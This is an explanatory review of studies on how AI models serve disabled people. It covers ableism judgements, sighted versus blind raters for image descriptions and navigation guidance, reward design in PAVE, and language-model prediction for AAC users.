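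Many focus group participants expected little of a chatbot and made allowances for it. One said it was easy to call a response offensive, "but it's AI, you know?" If disabled raters in preference training are this forgiving, they may accept answers they would object to from a person, and the reward model would learn to score those answers as acceptable.

The chatbot in this study is now very old, and later models have moved in the other direction. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, asked three models to write social media posts as a person with a disability, or with a specific condition such as blindness, autism or depression. They compared the resulting 1,080 posts with about 1,250 posts by disabled people on Reddit, using VADER to classify the tone. Between 96% and 99.7% of each model's posts were positive, whereas 53% of the real ones were negative.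 Disabled people wrote more about pain, doctors, jobs and money, while the models used words like "journey", "community" and "grateful" more often. GPT-4o mini's posts showed no sign of depression even when it was writing as a depressed person.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. The models had to introduce themselves, which invites a cheerful tone, while people often post on Reddit because something has gone wrong. About a sixth of the real posts came from a forum about depression. More importantly, the models also wrote almost only positive posts when the instructions didn't mention disability, so their cheerful tone isn't specific to disability. The posts they wrote as disabled people contained slightly more sadness and less joy than the others.

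The posts did differ in subject matter. Those written as disabled people featured "inclusion", "proud" and "victory", while those written as nobody in particular featured "career", "adventure" and "festival". Bombieri and colleagues also noticed that the disabled characters tended to face a challenge, grow and reach acceptance, whereas the others described their day, such as a hike followed by lunch with friends. This portrayal could easily pass a test for negative stereotypes, but it would be useless to a blind person who wants help writing an ordinary dating profile.

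### Can models recognize ableism?

If models judged ableism the way disabled people do, developers could use them to screen training data or supply preferences. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, tested whether they do, using 200 comments, mostly from social media, 175 of which were ableist. They asked 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people to rate comments from 1 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism, and gave four language models the same task.

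| Average rating | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |

Non-disabled people rated the ableist comments about a point lower than disabled people did. A rater pool with few disabled people would probably make the same error, and a reward model trained on its choices would penalize ableist answers too lightly.

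Not all the models make that error. On average, Llama and GPT-4 were closer to disabled people's ratings of ableism than non-disabled people were. But a model can be close on average and still disagree with disabled people about individual comments. Across the ableist comments, the correlation between each model's toxicity ratings and disabled people's was only 0.36 to 0.51. The models did worst on remarks that sound kind. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80.

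Models also overrated the ableism of a comment explaining that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated its ableism at 1.33, while Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A developer who used these models to filter training data could end up removing disabled people's own objections to ableism.

The participants had definitions of toxicity and ableism and the models didn't, which may account for part of the gap. Each comment also received only six or seven ratings from disabled people, so the averages for single comments are rough.

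Phutane and colleagues then showed 40 more disabled people the models' explanations of why a comment was or wasn't ableist. Participants found many of them vague, clinical or judgemental. One comment claimed that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light. Claude objected in general terms that this misunderstands disability, while a disabled participant offered a fact the commenter could learn from, that many people who are legally blind still have some vision.

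### When disabled readers preferred the AI

Smith and colleagues got a more favourable result for AI in the second half of their study. They gave just over 100 disabled people two sets of notes on a story about their own disability. Each set identified the ableist phrases, explained the problem and suggested a correction. GPT-4o had written one set, and the other came from annotations disabled people had made in the first half. Participants believed an AI had written both.

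Sentence by sentence, participants agreed with GPT-4o's notes and the human notes equally often, about 72% of the time. But overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's notes and 23.4% preferred the human ones, while the rest had no preference. Participants liked GPT-4o's notes for being concise and consistent. They found the human notes warmer and closer to real experience, but wordy, with corrections that didn't always match the explanations.

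This is some evidence against the idea that only disabled people can explain ableism in a way other disabled people accept. It doesn't really contradict the complaints about cold explanations, because those participants had no human alternative to compare with, and readers can find an AI's explanation cold but still prefer it to a muddled one.

The way the human notes were made also complicated the comparison between human and machine. The notes merged several people's comments. GPT-4o drafted the summaries, and the researchers then edited them to restore the participants' own wording. Some of the inconsistency that readers disliked probably came from combining the views of people who disagreed, so a single disabled editor might have beaten GPT-4o.

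The result is still awkward for preference training, because a developer who collected only the overall picks would conclude that disabled people prefer GPT-4o's judgement about ableism, when the sentence-level ratings show no such difference. The picks mostly reflected a preference for tidy writing. They would also hide serious objections from some readers, one of whom said that GPT-4o had weakened a story about a Deaf character by removing the mention of Deafness.

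### Where the harm could come from

All of these researchers tested finished models, so none showed that preference training caused the harm they found. Different faults may well have different causes.

When a model recommends a screen reader to a deaf person, it seems either to lack the relevant knowledge or to fail to use it. Panda and colleagues gave two small models a list of assistive technologies sorted by disability, and scores on speech questions mostly improved. One model's average for speech and technology rose from 7.05 to 7.69 out of ten. Because a list of facts could reduce the error, raters' preferences probably had little to do with it, though scores on vision questions mostly fell slightly.

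Stereotypes in stories could come from the text used in pretraining, as many focus group participants suspected. Relentless cheerfulness could come from developers overcorrecting while trying to remove negative bias, as Bombieri and colleagues suggest, from raters who like uplifting answers, or from cheerful examples in supervised fine-tuning. Of the three behaviors, the list of outdoor dangers is most plausibly a result of preference training, because raters reward answers that do what the user asked.

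Comparing different companies' models doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Llama 4 Maverick gave harmful answers twice as often as Phi-4, but the two differ in size and pretraining data as well as safety training.

Comparing one model with and without preference training might show that the training helps. A model fresh from pretraining would probably continue an argument that blind people shouldn't vote, and developers use raters partly to teach models to decline such requests. Preference training could have made models much less insulting to disabled people while doing nothing about the hot pan, and a finished model's harm rate wouldn't show whether this had happened.

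## Whether sighted raters can stand in for blind users

In *DisaBench*, disabled people judged the answers themselves. Recruiting them takes time and money, so researchers who want answers that suit blind users often ask sighted people to rate in their place. Sighted raters can judge some things at least as well as blind people can, such as whether a photo description is true. They are likely to be worse at judging how tiring an answer is to listen to, because they normally read answers.

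### How an answer reaches a listener

A screen reader reads in sequence, so a blind person hears the first sentence of an answer without knowing how much follows. At 200 words a minute, they wait 90 seconds for a step that comes after 300 words, although many experienced users set the speech much faster.

Screen reader users can press a key to jump to the next heading, as long as the app has marked it up as one, and other keys to jump to links, buttons and lists. They hear an announcement such as "heading level 2" before the heading itself. A developer who removed all formatting for blind users would therefore take away one of their best tools for skimming.

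Assistants usually write their formatting as punctuation, such as vertical bars between table cells, which the app converts into a real table. If the conversion fails, the user may hear the punctuation. Code can also be hard to follow, since a screen reader may speak every space, slash and asterisk. Even a properly coded table takes effort, because the listener goes through it cell by cell. Someone comparing two medicines on five points has to remember the figures for one while listening to those for the other.

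Whether an answer is usable thus depends on the app as well as the model, and preference training changes only the model.

### Faults in the app and faults in the answer

Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind and visually impaired people who used assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The participants shared their screens and let the researchers hear their screen readers. All 19 showed that ChatGPT's buttons for copying, regenerating and downvoting an answer had no labels. The downvote button matters most because if a developer trains on users' votes, and blind users can't tell which button casts one, their objections will be missing from the data.

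ChatGPT had no suitable headings for moving between messages. Some participants jumped between graphics instead, because the screen reader announced the small icon beside each message. Another copied every answer into a notepad and read it there.

Some of this had improved by the time of *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users* (Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna, 2025), in which three blind and two sighted accessibility experts tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT and Copilot now put a heading before each message. Gemini's headings contained the user's question, which made it clear where each one led, while Perplexity had no headings marking messages. With ChatGPT and Copilot, the screen reader read a finished answer aloud immediately. With Gemini, it announced only that there was a response, and the user had to find the text. Returning to an answer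 to reread it took many keystrokes in all four tools. An automatic accessibility checker had nevertheless scored every page above 90%.

Developers can fix faults like these without retraining the model, and recruiting different raters would not fix them.

*Finding the Signal in the Noise* (Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports what 14 blind people said about using AI tools and online forums to get help with computer problems. Much of what they described was a problem with the answers themselves. One common complaint was about instructions that depend on sight. In one example, a user told ChatGPT they were blind and asked for screen-reader-friendly steps for sharing an Excel document, and the answer included an instruction to click the green button.

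Participants also received directions to menus and buttons that don't exist. A sighted user can often see at once that a menu isn't there, but a blind user has to search the whole interface before concluding that the answer was wrong.

Four of the 14 participants said answers were long and buried the important steps in background, even after they had asked for short ones. Ten wanted structured, step-by-step answers, and one explained that lists helped because a screen reader can jump between them. Participants also wanted checkpoints that told them what they should hear if a step had worked. A sighted rater, who can tell by looking whether a step has worked, might easily see a checkpoint as padding and choose the answer without it.

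Most of Adnin and Das's participants, by contrast, thought ChatGPT's bulleted style made its writing robotic or formulaic. The two findings are compatible, because those participants were discussing the quality of its prose, and many used it to draft things like emails and cover letters. Bullets can spoil a cover letter and still be the best format for instructions. A reward model that learned from either group alone to always favor or always avoid bullets would serve blind people badly on the other kind of task.

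Neither set of interviews shows which stage of training caused the faults. The mention of the green button could easily come from pretraining. Kodandaram and colleagues note that Microsoft's instructions for inserting a table in Word explain where to click but give no keyboard steps, and models learn from a lot of writing like this. Preference training might then fail to correct this, since raters who can see the button have no reason to object. The participants were also fairly experienced, so beginners may have other problems.

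### What blind users cannot check

Be My Eyes is an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, who describe what the phone's camera shows. It piloted an AI alternative with OpenAI in 2023, and the feature that followed, Be My AI, describes photos and answers questions about them. By early 2024, all 19 participants in Adnin and Das's study used Be My AI regularly, although the researchers had sought out people with experience of such tools.

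Almost all the participants liked how much Be My AI told them. They said sighted people tended to offer a sentence or two, whereas Be My AI worked systematically from foreground to background and covered clothes, colours and objects. One said they had grown used to its descriptions because some sighted people have no idea what blind people want to know. If that is right, sighted raters may be poor judges of what a description should include.

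But the participants couldn't easily tell when a description was false. Adnin and Das gave them a photo of a man with a white cane and a dog. Be My AI put the cane in the wrong hand and called the dog a guide dog, although it wore no harness. A few participants doubted that the dog was a Rottweiler, because few guide dogs are Rottweilers. The mistake about the cane was harder to catch, since nothing in the description made it implausible. One participant, trying to explain it, wrongly guessed that the photo had been turned around during uploading. Even people who were otherwise sceptical of AI tended to trust Be My AI, partly because its descriptions seemed detailed.

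A blind rater can't check a description against the picture, so they could choose a rich but false description over a plain but true one, and a reward model would learn to favour convincing detail. Developers need sighted raters to judge whether a description is true.

### Blind and sighted ratings of the same descriptions

Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) compared the two groups directly in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* by having both rate the same image descriptions. Crowdworkers first described images that appeared in Wikipedia articles. Sixteen blind or low-vision people and 59 sighted people then rated descriptions on five-point scales for overall quality, how well the reader could imagine the picture, whether the details were relevant, whether any were irrelevant, and how well the image fitted the article. The sighted participants answered before seeing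 the image and again afterwards. The comparison used 68 descriptions, each rated by four of the blind or low-vision participants.

Blind and sighted participants' ratings were significantly correlated on every question, whether or not the sighted participants had seen the image. In both groups, a description's relevance to the article predicted its overall rating about as strongly as being able to imagine the picture did. For example, if a photo in an article about sculpture shows a gazebo and a statue, a precise description of only the gazebo is little use.

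This is good evidence for proxy raters, but it doesn't show that they are interchangeable with blind raters. With 68 descriptions, even a correlation of 0.24 would be statistically significant. The descriptions also ranged from very poor to very good, which makes agreement easier. In preference training, raters often have to choose between two passable answers, and people who agree about the extremes may still disagree about which passable answer is better.

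Blind participants tended to rate longer descriptions higher, and length alone accounted for about 15% of the variation in their ratings. Length made no consistent difference to sighted participants' ratings. Kreiss and colleagues suggest that this may be connected to popular guidelines, which often recommend short descriptions. If so, the sighted participants were applying a mistaken rule about what blind people want.

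Recruiting more sighted raters would not solve this. Random errors average out with more raters, but if sighted raters as a group don't care about something that blind people value, adding more of them won't show that it matters.

The result also complicates the idea that blind users need short answers. The crowdworkers' descriptions averaged 25 words, so even a "long" one was much shorter than a typical chatbot answer. Extra detail about a picture gives blind people information they can't get by looking, while a long preamble to instructions just delays the first step. Blind users seem to want length where it adds information, so a reward model that simply scored short answers higher would score image descriptions wrongly.

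The blind sample was small for practical reasons. Kreiss and colleagues recruited sighted participants on a crowdwork website, but they report that such websites are inaccessible to blind workers, so they recruited blind participants through email lists. They paid each blind participant $75, about twelve times the $6.15 they paid each sighted one, although both groups rated a similar number of descriptions. The blind participants also answered open-ended questions, and most took 1.5 to 2.5 hours.

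A promising correlation between blind and sighted people's ratings can soon become a reason to use sighted raters. *ContextRef* (2023), a later benchmark for image descriptions, adopted the same questions and cited that correlation. Its participants were sighted, since they rated 204 descriptions before and after seeing the image.

### Teaching a scorer to prefer descriptions

An automatic scorer could replace both groups if its scores matched blind people's ratings. Developers often evaluate descriptions with CLIP, a model that measures how closely a text matches an image. CLIP doesn't distinguish a description, which replaces the image, from a caption, which adds to it. "Jimi Hendrix, Fillmore East, 1968" is a helpful caption, but a blind person can't learn from it what the photo looks like.

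Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024), in *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, retrained CLIP on about 97,000 images, each with a description and a caption. The main version of their training minimized −log σ(d − c), where d is the description's score and c is the caption's. Developers use the same loss to train reward models, but here the description always counted as the winner. The original CLIP scored the description higher in 49% of cases, which is about chance, and the retrained versions did so in about 90%.

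They then compared CLIP's scores with the ratings Kreiss and colleagues collected. The table gives correlations between CLIP's scores and each group's ratings, not between the two groups' ratings.

| Ratings compared with CLIP's scores | Original CLIP | Retrained CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Blind participants, overall quality | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Sighted participants before seeing the image, overall quality | −0.01 | 0.20 |
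| Sighted participants after seeing the image, overall quality | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Blind participants, absence of irrelevant detail | 0.09 | −0.01 |

The figures for the retrained model are averages over five runs of one version. Zur and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, so they could attribute the improvement to the training, which studies of finished assistants can't do. The scores moved closer to blind people's ratings even though no blind person supplied a judgement for the training. This is a small, encouraging example of generalization to minority needs, but people often write image descriptions for those who can't see the image, so the training texts may already have reflected what blind people need.

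The improvement was also limited. With a correlation of 0.29, CLIP's scores accounted for only about 8% of the variation in blind participants' ratings. The retrained model was no better at recognizing irrelevant detail, probably because the training ignored the article around the image. CLIP only scores texts, so this experiment doesn't show that an assistant trained on such scores would write better texts.

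Scores can also match blind people's ratings for the wrong reason. Kreiss and colleagues tested SPURTS, which rates a text's style without considering the image. Its scores correlated with blind participants' overall ratings, but mainly because both were higher for longer descriptions. Length explained about 15% of the variation in those ratings, and adding SPURTS raised this to less than 17%. SPURTS scores also tended to be higher for descriptions that blind participants thought contained too much irrelevant detail. A reward model biased towards long answers could pass a simple comparison with blind raters in the same way.

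### VL-Guide: from six blind judges to 25 sighted ones

Mistakes in a description matter more when it guides someone along a street. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, wanted an automatic judge of such guidance. They worried that collecting many ratings from blind people would be unsafe and impractical, so they asked a few blind people what mattered and then had sighted people rate the guidance by those criteria.

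The researchers started with 1,152 photos of streets and other places where people walk. GPT-4o mini wrote requests that a blind pedestrian might make about each scene, and 24 sighted annotators removed the implausible ones, such as "Look in the mirror". Two annotators checked each request and agreed 62% of the time. Blind participants later confirmed that the requests were good, but they didn't write any, so the data would lack any need that GPT-4o mini's requests didn't cover and the annotators didn't think of.

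Several models then answered the requests. A panel of six blind or low-vision people judged a sample of the answers for fear, actionability (whether they could act on the answer), sufficiency, conciseness and overall quality. The answers already reduced their fear and gave them something they could do. The panel mainly criticised how the answers presented information. They strongly preferred a brief overview followed by details, with clear directions and distances in metres or steps. They found little value in generic warnings to watch out for cars or pedestrians, which GPT-4o mini often added.

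The researchers turned this into a template and ran a second round. Participants strongly preferred answers that followed the template. They also preferred answers that a person had edited, though they didn't know which ones these were. They disagreed about whether extra detail was worth the extra length.

Six people can reveal a problem, but they are too few to show how common a preference is. If only 61% of blind people preferred the overview format, all six members of a random panel would still prefer it about one time in twenty.

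For the main dataset, models wrote new answers using the template, and 25 sighted annotators scored them. Kim, An and colleagues accepted that these annotators couldn't judge a blind person's experience, so they replaced two of the measures with ones the annotators could check against a photo.

| What blind participants judged | What sighted annotators judged |
|---|---|
| Actionability | Accuracy of directions; accuracy of distances |
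| Fear | Whether the answer identifies hazards; whether it invents anything |
| Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Conciseness | Conciseness |
| Overall quality | Overall quality |

Sighted raters can represent blind users' need for accurate information well. Someone who can see the photo is better placed than a blind person to notice when an answer puts the steps on the right and they are actually on the left. Blind users' preference for an overview first is also preserved, but only because the researchers built it into the answers before anyone scored them.

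Sighted raters can only partly judge whether a blind user could act on an instruction. "The entrance is ten metres ahead, slightly to the right" may be accurate, but a person with a cane might find it easier to follow the kerb until it ends. An annotator checking direction and distance would give the instruction full marks and might not think of the kerb.

The annotators' scoring mostly misses whether an answer causes fear. An answer could list every hazard correctly and still make someone too anxious to move. Scoring answers on whether they identify hazards could even bring back warnings that blind participants disliked, such as "watch out for cars", because they mention a hazard. The researchers justified dropping fear by saying that the first answers had already reduced it, but the annotators were scoring new answers.

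The criteria are still called sufficiency and conciseness, but they are now judged by sighted raters, who can skim the text in a few seconds and see in the photo whatever the text omits. The blind participants disagreed with one another about how to balance the two criteria, and an average of two or three sighted scores can't represent that disagreement. The differences over length in Kreiss and colleagues' study are another reason for caution.

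The last stage of the new judge's training used about 1,570 examples scored by GPT-4o mini rather than by people. Kim, An and colleagues report that the judge matches human scores better than existing judges do, but the human scores in their own test data came from sighted people. The result shows that the judge can predict how sighted annotators will apply criteria adapted from blind people, which is useful, but it doesn't show that blind people would agree with the scores.

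### A smaller job for sighted raters

In *Sightation Counts*, an overlapping team (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked sighted people to assess model-written descriptions of diagrams instead of writing their own. Sighted people can reliably check whether a description matches a diagram, and this task doesn't require them to decide from scratch what a blind student would want to hear. According to the project's page, the team worked with two schools for the blind and more than 30 sighted annotators.

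Blind educators found the results useful. Their approval is better evidence than sighted raters' scores alone, because blind teachers know both the subject and what it is like to learn it without seeing the diagram. But an experienced teacher may follow a description that confuses a 12-year-old hearing about the water cycle for the first time. Testing what students learned would show whether the descriptions work for them too.

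### PAVE: a reward based on blind people's criteria

In *PAVE*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) used criteria of this kind to train models, not only to judge them. They drew on EgoBlind, an existing dataset of first-person videos from blind people's daily lives, with questions that blind users had verified. A model had to answer questions such as how to open a suitcase or whether it was safe to cross a street.

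GPT-4o mini first scored each of the dataset's reference answers on six criteria, and a second model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, rewrote those that scored below 85 out of 100. Four people then checked the results against the videos. For the suitcase, the original answer was "Just open it." The new one gave the zip's location and an instruction to pull it all the way around. A blind person would very likely prefer the new answer.

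The six criteria cover the accuracy of directions and distances, safety and actionability, invented content, sufficiency and conciseness. They come from VL-Guide and closely resemble what the sighted annotators scored. They no longer include fear, which blind participants had judged directly.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the new answers and added a simple rule that changed each model's instructions according to the first word of the question. They then used reinforcement learning. GPT-4o mini, which training left unchanged, judged each answer's correctness, C, as 0 or 1, and its quality, S, from 0 to 5 on the six criteria. The reward was

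R = 2C + S / 5.

A wrong answer can earn at most 1 and a correct one earns at least 2, so good phrasing can't make up for a false statement. Suppose a person in a car asks how to get out. "Pull the door handle" is correct, and with a quality score of 3 it earns 2.6. Adding that the handle is on their right and that they should pull it towards them would raise the quality score to 5 and the reward to 3.

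For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers used only questions where some answers were right and others wrong, or where all eight were right but their quality scores differed by at least two points. In the second case, the model learned only from the differences in quality.

The table shows how accuracy and quality changed on 1,091 test questions.

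| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning, with the question rule | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 54.4%; quality 2.91 | 66.1%; quality 3.19 | 67.0%; quality 3.29 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 51.0%; quality 2.85 | 63.1%; quality 3.11 | 63.8%; quality 3.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9%; quality 2.73 | 55.3%; quality 2.85 | 55.6%; quality 2.85 |

By testing the stages separately, Li and colleagues showed that very little of the improvement came from the reward. Reinforcement learning added less than one percentage point to each model's accuracy, or between four and ten more correct answers out of 1,091. Fine-tuning on good examples raised accuracy much more. A developer might therefore help blind users more by improving the example answers than by refining the reward.

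Even the larger gains are uncertain, because GPT-4o mini both assigned the training rewards and scored the test. Models can learn to produce what a particular judge scores highly, and this judge is from the same model family as the one whose generic warnings the VL-Guide panel disliked. The researchers had also rewritten the test's reference answers in the same way as the training answers, so some of the improvement could come from matching that style.

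On questions about using tools and appliances, two of the three models did worse after training. Qwen's accuracy fell from 72% to 49%. Li and colleagues explain that before training, the models often listed several possibilities, such as a button and a handle, and got credit if one was right. They treat this as guessing, but a blind person standing at a door could quickly feel for both.

The trained models also gave very short answers. InternVL's averaged 6.4 tokens, compared with 10.4 for a version fine-tuned without PAVE's other steps. Li and colleagues regard this brevity as an advantage for people who listen to the answers. In one example, a blind person asked whether the way to an escalator was clear when a pedestrian was standing directly ahead. PAVE's whole answer was "No", which GPT-4o mini rated 5 out of 5 for quality.

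That answer is correct and could prevent a collision, but it doesn't tell the person what is in the way or whether to wait or go around. Blind people supplied the videos and verified the questions, but Li and colleagues don't report having them judge the answers.

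## People who speak through communication devices

A blind person can ask an assistant to redo a poor description, but once an AAC user's device speaks a sentence written by a language model, someone has already heard it as the user's own words. The sentence may be polite, grammatical and easy to follow, yet not be what the user meant or how they would have said it. Making speech fluent for the listener can therefore conflict with authorship, the user's control over what they say and how.

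AAC users sometimes give up a little of that control because entering text is so slow. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that speech exceeds 150 words a minute, while text entry can fall to 2. People who type with one finger or by eye gaze typically manage 8 to 10, according to *‘What I Think about When I Type about Talking’* (2025), whose first author sometimes uses AAC herself. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* reports that typing through a brain implant reached 22 words a minute in a trial with two paralysed people.

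| How the person communicates | Words a minute | Time for a 20-word reply |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 150 | 8 seconds |
| Typing through a brain implant | 22 | 55 seconds |
| One finger or eye gaze | 8–10 | 2 to 2.5 minutes |
| Slowest text entry, such as selecting letters with a single switch | about 2 | 10 minutes |

After ten minutes, everyone else has probably changed the subject.

### Predicting letters, words and sentences

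Some devices require several actions to select one letter, so predicting the next letter helps. In Dasher, for example, the user steers a cursor through boxes that contain letters, and more likely letters get bigger boxes. A bad prediction slows the user down but doesn't change the message, because the user still picks every letter.

A keyboard with word prediction offers a few words and updates them after each keystroke, but the user still approves each word. Someone who has typed "I need my w" might see "wallet" and "wheelchair" and complete either word with one selection.

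With whole-utterance prediction, the model writes a phrase or sentence from a few letters or keywords, and the user decides whether to speak it. This can save the most effort, but much of the wording comes from the model. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, present SpeakFaster, a system of this kind. The user types the first letter of each word, and a language model uses those letters and the conversation so far to suggest five sentences.

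In one SpeakFaster example, the user types "ishpitb" to say "I saw him play in the bedroom". Typing that sentence in full takes 29 keystrokes, including spaces. Typing seven initials and making one selection takes eight, a saving of 72%. But "I saw him play in the backyard" has the same initials. If the user selects that sentence by mistake, or accepts it because correcting it is too tiring, the count is still eight keystrokes, but the device says something false. SpeakFaster lets users spell out a word or replace a wrong one, but each correction takes more selections.

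More context can help the model predict what the user wants to say. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (2026) describes an interface that also gives the model the user's field of view, nearby sounds and the emotion behind the message. Frisch and colleagues point out that AAC users, or the people around them, may not want a device that watches and listens all the time.

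### Does ordinary text resemble AAC text?

Web pages, the main source of pretraining text, don't read much like conversation. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, Gaines and Vertanen (2025) measured how much this difference affects predicting the next letter of a sentence.

The researchers first had to predict single letters using models that predict tokens. Someone who has typed "yeste" is almost certainly writing "yesterday", but models are seldom trained on text with the word split at that point, so one model gave "r" a probability of less than 0.5% as the next letter. The researchers' algorithm removes the unfinished word, has the model write it again, and keeps only the versions that match the letters already typed. This raised the probability of "r" to 99.99%.

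They then fine-tuned OPT-350M, a model small enough to run on a user's own device, on everyday dialogues and text messages. This was further next-token training, not preference training. They scored the model by perplexity, where lower is better and 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely letters.

| Test text | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
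| Written messages invented by crowdworkers | 2.40 | 2.10 |
| Spoken remarks invented by crowdworkers | 2.15 | 2.01 |
| Replies to common conversational situations | 2.20 | 2.01 |
| Messages that people with ALS, a progressive paralysing disease, saved for voice banking | 2.39 | 2.13 |
| Presentations by one AAC user | 2.24 | 2.28 |

Conversational training helped with all the text except that written by an established AAC user. That person's sentences averaged 94 characters, compared with 31 and 40 in the two sets written by crowdworkers. The effect on typing would be small. In a simulation of a keyboard with five word predictions, fine-tuning raised the share of keystrokes saved on the spoken remarks from 65.1% to 67.2% and lowered it on the presentations from 63.1% to 62.7%.

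This is good evidence that ordinary training text differs from the short, simple conversation that researchers use to approximate AAC, but weaker evidence about what AAC users write. The one AAC user was giving prepared talks about their life, and the fine-tuning might have helped them when chatting with a friend. Gaines and Vertanen had no AAC users' text to train on, because it is hard to obtain for practical, ethical and privacy reasons. They expect much larger gains from adapting a model to each user's own writing.

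### No standard AAC user

*It's Complicated*, which Gaines and Vertanen also worked on, criticizes AAC systems "optimized for a hypothetical standard user". The same person may want to sound casual with a friend and exact with a doctor. Someone with ALS may want few predictions in the morning and whole-sentence predictions by evening, when their eyes are tired. Frisch and colleagues argue that a high typing speed can hide the loss of a user's own voice, so they propose measuring several things together.

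| What to measure | Proposed ways to measure it |
|---|---|
| Speed | Words a minute; time taken to respond |
| Accuracy | Similarity in meaning to what the user intended; how often users correct a suggestion or accept one that is close enough |
| Effort | Number of switch presses; questionnaires about workload |
| Identity | Users' ratings of whether the voice feels like an extension of themselves; diaries |
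| Success in the conversation | Whether the user got what they asked for or managed to take a turn; interviews with the people they talked to |

Accuracy is the hardest of these to measure, because researchers need to know what the user meant. They can give users a sentence to copy, but then the sentence doesn't express the user's own thought. Frisch and colleagues suggest having users go back over their logs and rate how well each sentence matched what they meant. They describe AI features but haven't tested them with AAC users.

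### What AAC users think of generated phrases

In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 AAC users try live suggestions from a language model for extending short replies, answering questions about themselves and asking for help. Participants expected the suggestions to save time and effort, but wanted them to reflect their own style. Borgula (2023) reports in *Stephanie Valencia Explores How Large Language Models Can Accommodate People with Disabilities* that some suggestions were too formal for the situation or hid the user's personality.

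A small change in wording can also change the meaning. When a conversation partner asked how it was going and the user typed "OK", the options included "I'm doing well, thanks", which may claim more than someone who is only OK wants to say.

The SpeakFaster study mainly measured speed. Nineteen people who don't use AAC tried the system on a phone, and it made no significant difference to their typing speed overall. They were about 13% faster when copying set dialogues and 10% slower when writing their own replies. Two men with ALS who type by eye gaze gained much more. In the lab, one went from 4.05 to 6.54 words a minute on set dialogues, a gain of 61%. The other reached 10.4 words a minute in test conversations, 29% above his usual speed in daily life.

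The two groups differed because reading five suggestions takes time, which is worthwhile only if keystrokes are slow. A keystroke took the phone users about half a second and the first eye-gaze user 3.5 to 5 seconds. A developer who tested SpeakFaster only on people typing by hand might have abandoned it, so proxy raters can be misleading even about something as measurable as speed.

The study shows less about authorship. In the lab's unscripted conversations, participants had to keep each reply under ten words and leave out personal information, where their own style might matter most. The first eye-gaze user went from 4.37 to 6.38 words a minute in those conversations, but the gain wasn't statistically significant.

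Timing matters more for jokes. For *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven AAC users. Five of them then tried four joke-writing interfaces in role-played conversations, such as ordering a pizza. The fully automatic interface wrote a joke from the last few remarks, while another let the user choose which remark to joke about.

The interface that let users choose a remark from the conversation got the best ratings for matching what they wanted to say, with three of the five rating it positively. But nobody rated it as helpful for making jokes, partly because scrolling through the conversation was hard by joystick or eye gaze. Of the four people who tried the automatic interface, two found it helpful and two were neutral. One participant, quoted in the University of Maryland's *Should AI tell a joke with you or for you*, said the AI "matched my intentions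 and also influenced it". With so few people, the rankings could easily change, but asking only which interface was better would have failed to separate convenience from whether users could say what they meant.

### A model trained on one person's words

Tobias Weinberg, who led the joke study and has used AAC full-time for over a decade, also tested a model of his own speech. For *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Valencia and colleagues (2025) collected 19,764 messages he had typed in face-to-face conversations over seven months. They fine-tuned several language models on them, and he compared how each completed openings such as "my research is". He chose GPT-4.1-mini because it sounded most like him in both English and Spanish, then used it for three months.

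He accepted only 153 suggestions while writing 6,564 messages. He took 114 of those in full, and the average length was 7.5 words. The model was good at explaining his research and at Argentine slang. When he was at an airport and late for a flight, he rejected all 130 suggestions.

Personalization also caused problems. Some suggestions mentioned his religious background in work conversations where it didn't belong. People reading his screen sometimes mistook a suggestion for what he was about to say. He also noticed that the suggestions steered him towards familiar topics and phrases. One included a detail about a study's method that he hadn't planned to mention, but he kept it because it was accurate and useful.

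Weinberg types quickly and has only minor motor disabilities, so he could refuse almost everything without much trouble. Someone who types 2 words a minute might accept far more, including sentences they like less.

### What a typical rater would reward

Suppose a friend asks an AAC user whether they are coming on Saturday, and the user types "no tired". One suggested reply is "No, I'm tired." Another is "Thanks so much for asking! I'm a little tired, so I'll have to miss it this time." A typical rater would probably pick the second because it is warmer and more complete. The user might prefer the second for their manager and the first for their sister. They might reject both if they meant they were tired of parties.

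A rater can judge whether a suggested reply is grammatical and fits the conversation, but not whether it is what the AAC user meant. Nobody else can check the user's intention the way sighted people can check a photo description. Recruiting other AAC users as raters wouldn't solve this, although they would probably notice more quickly that a suggestion sounds stiff or takes too long to read.

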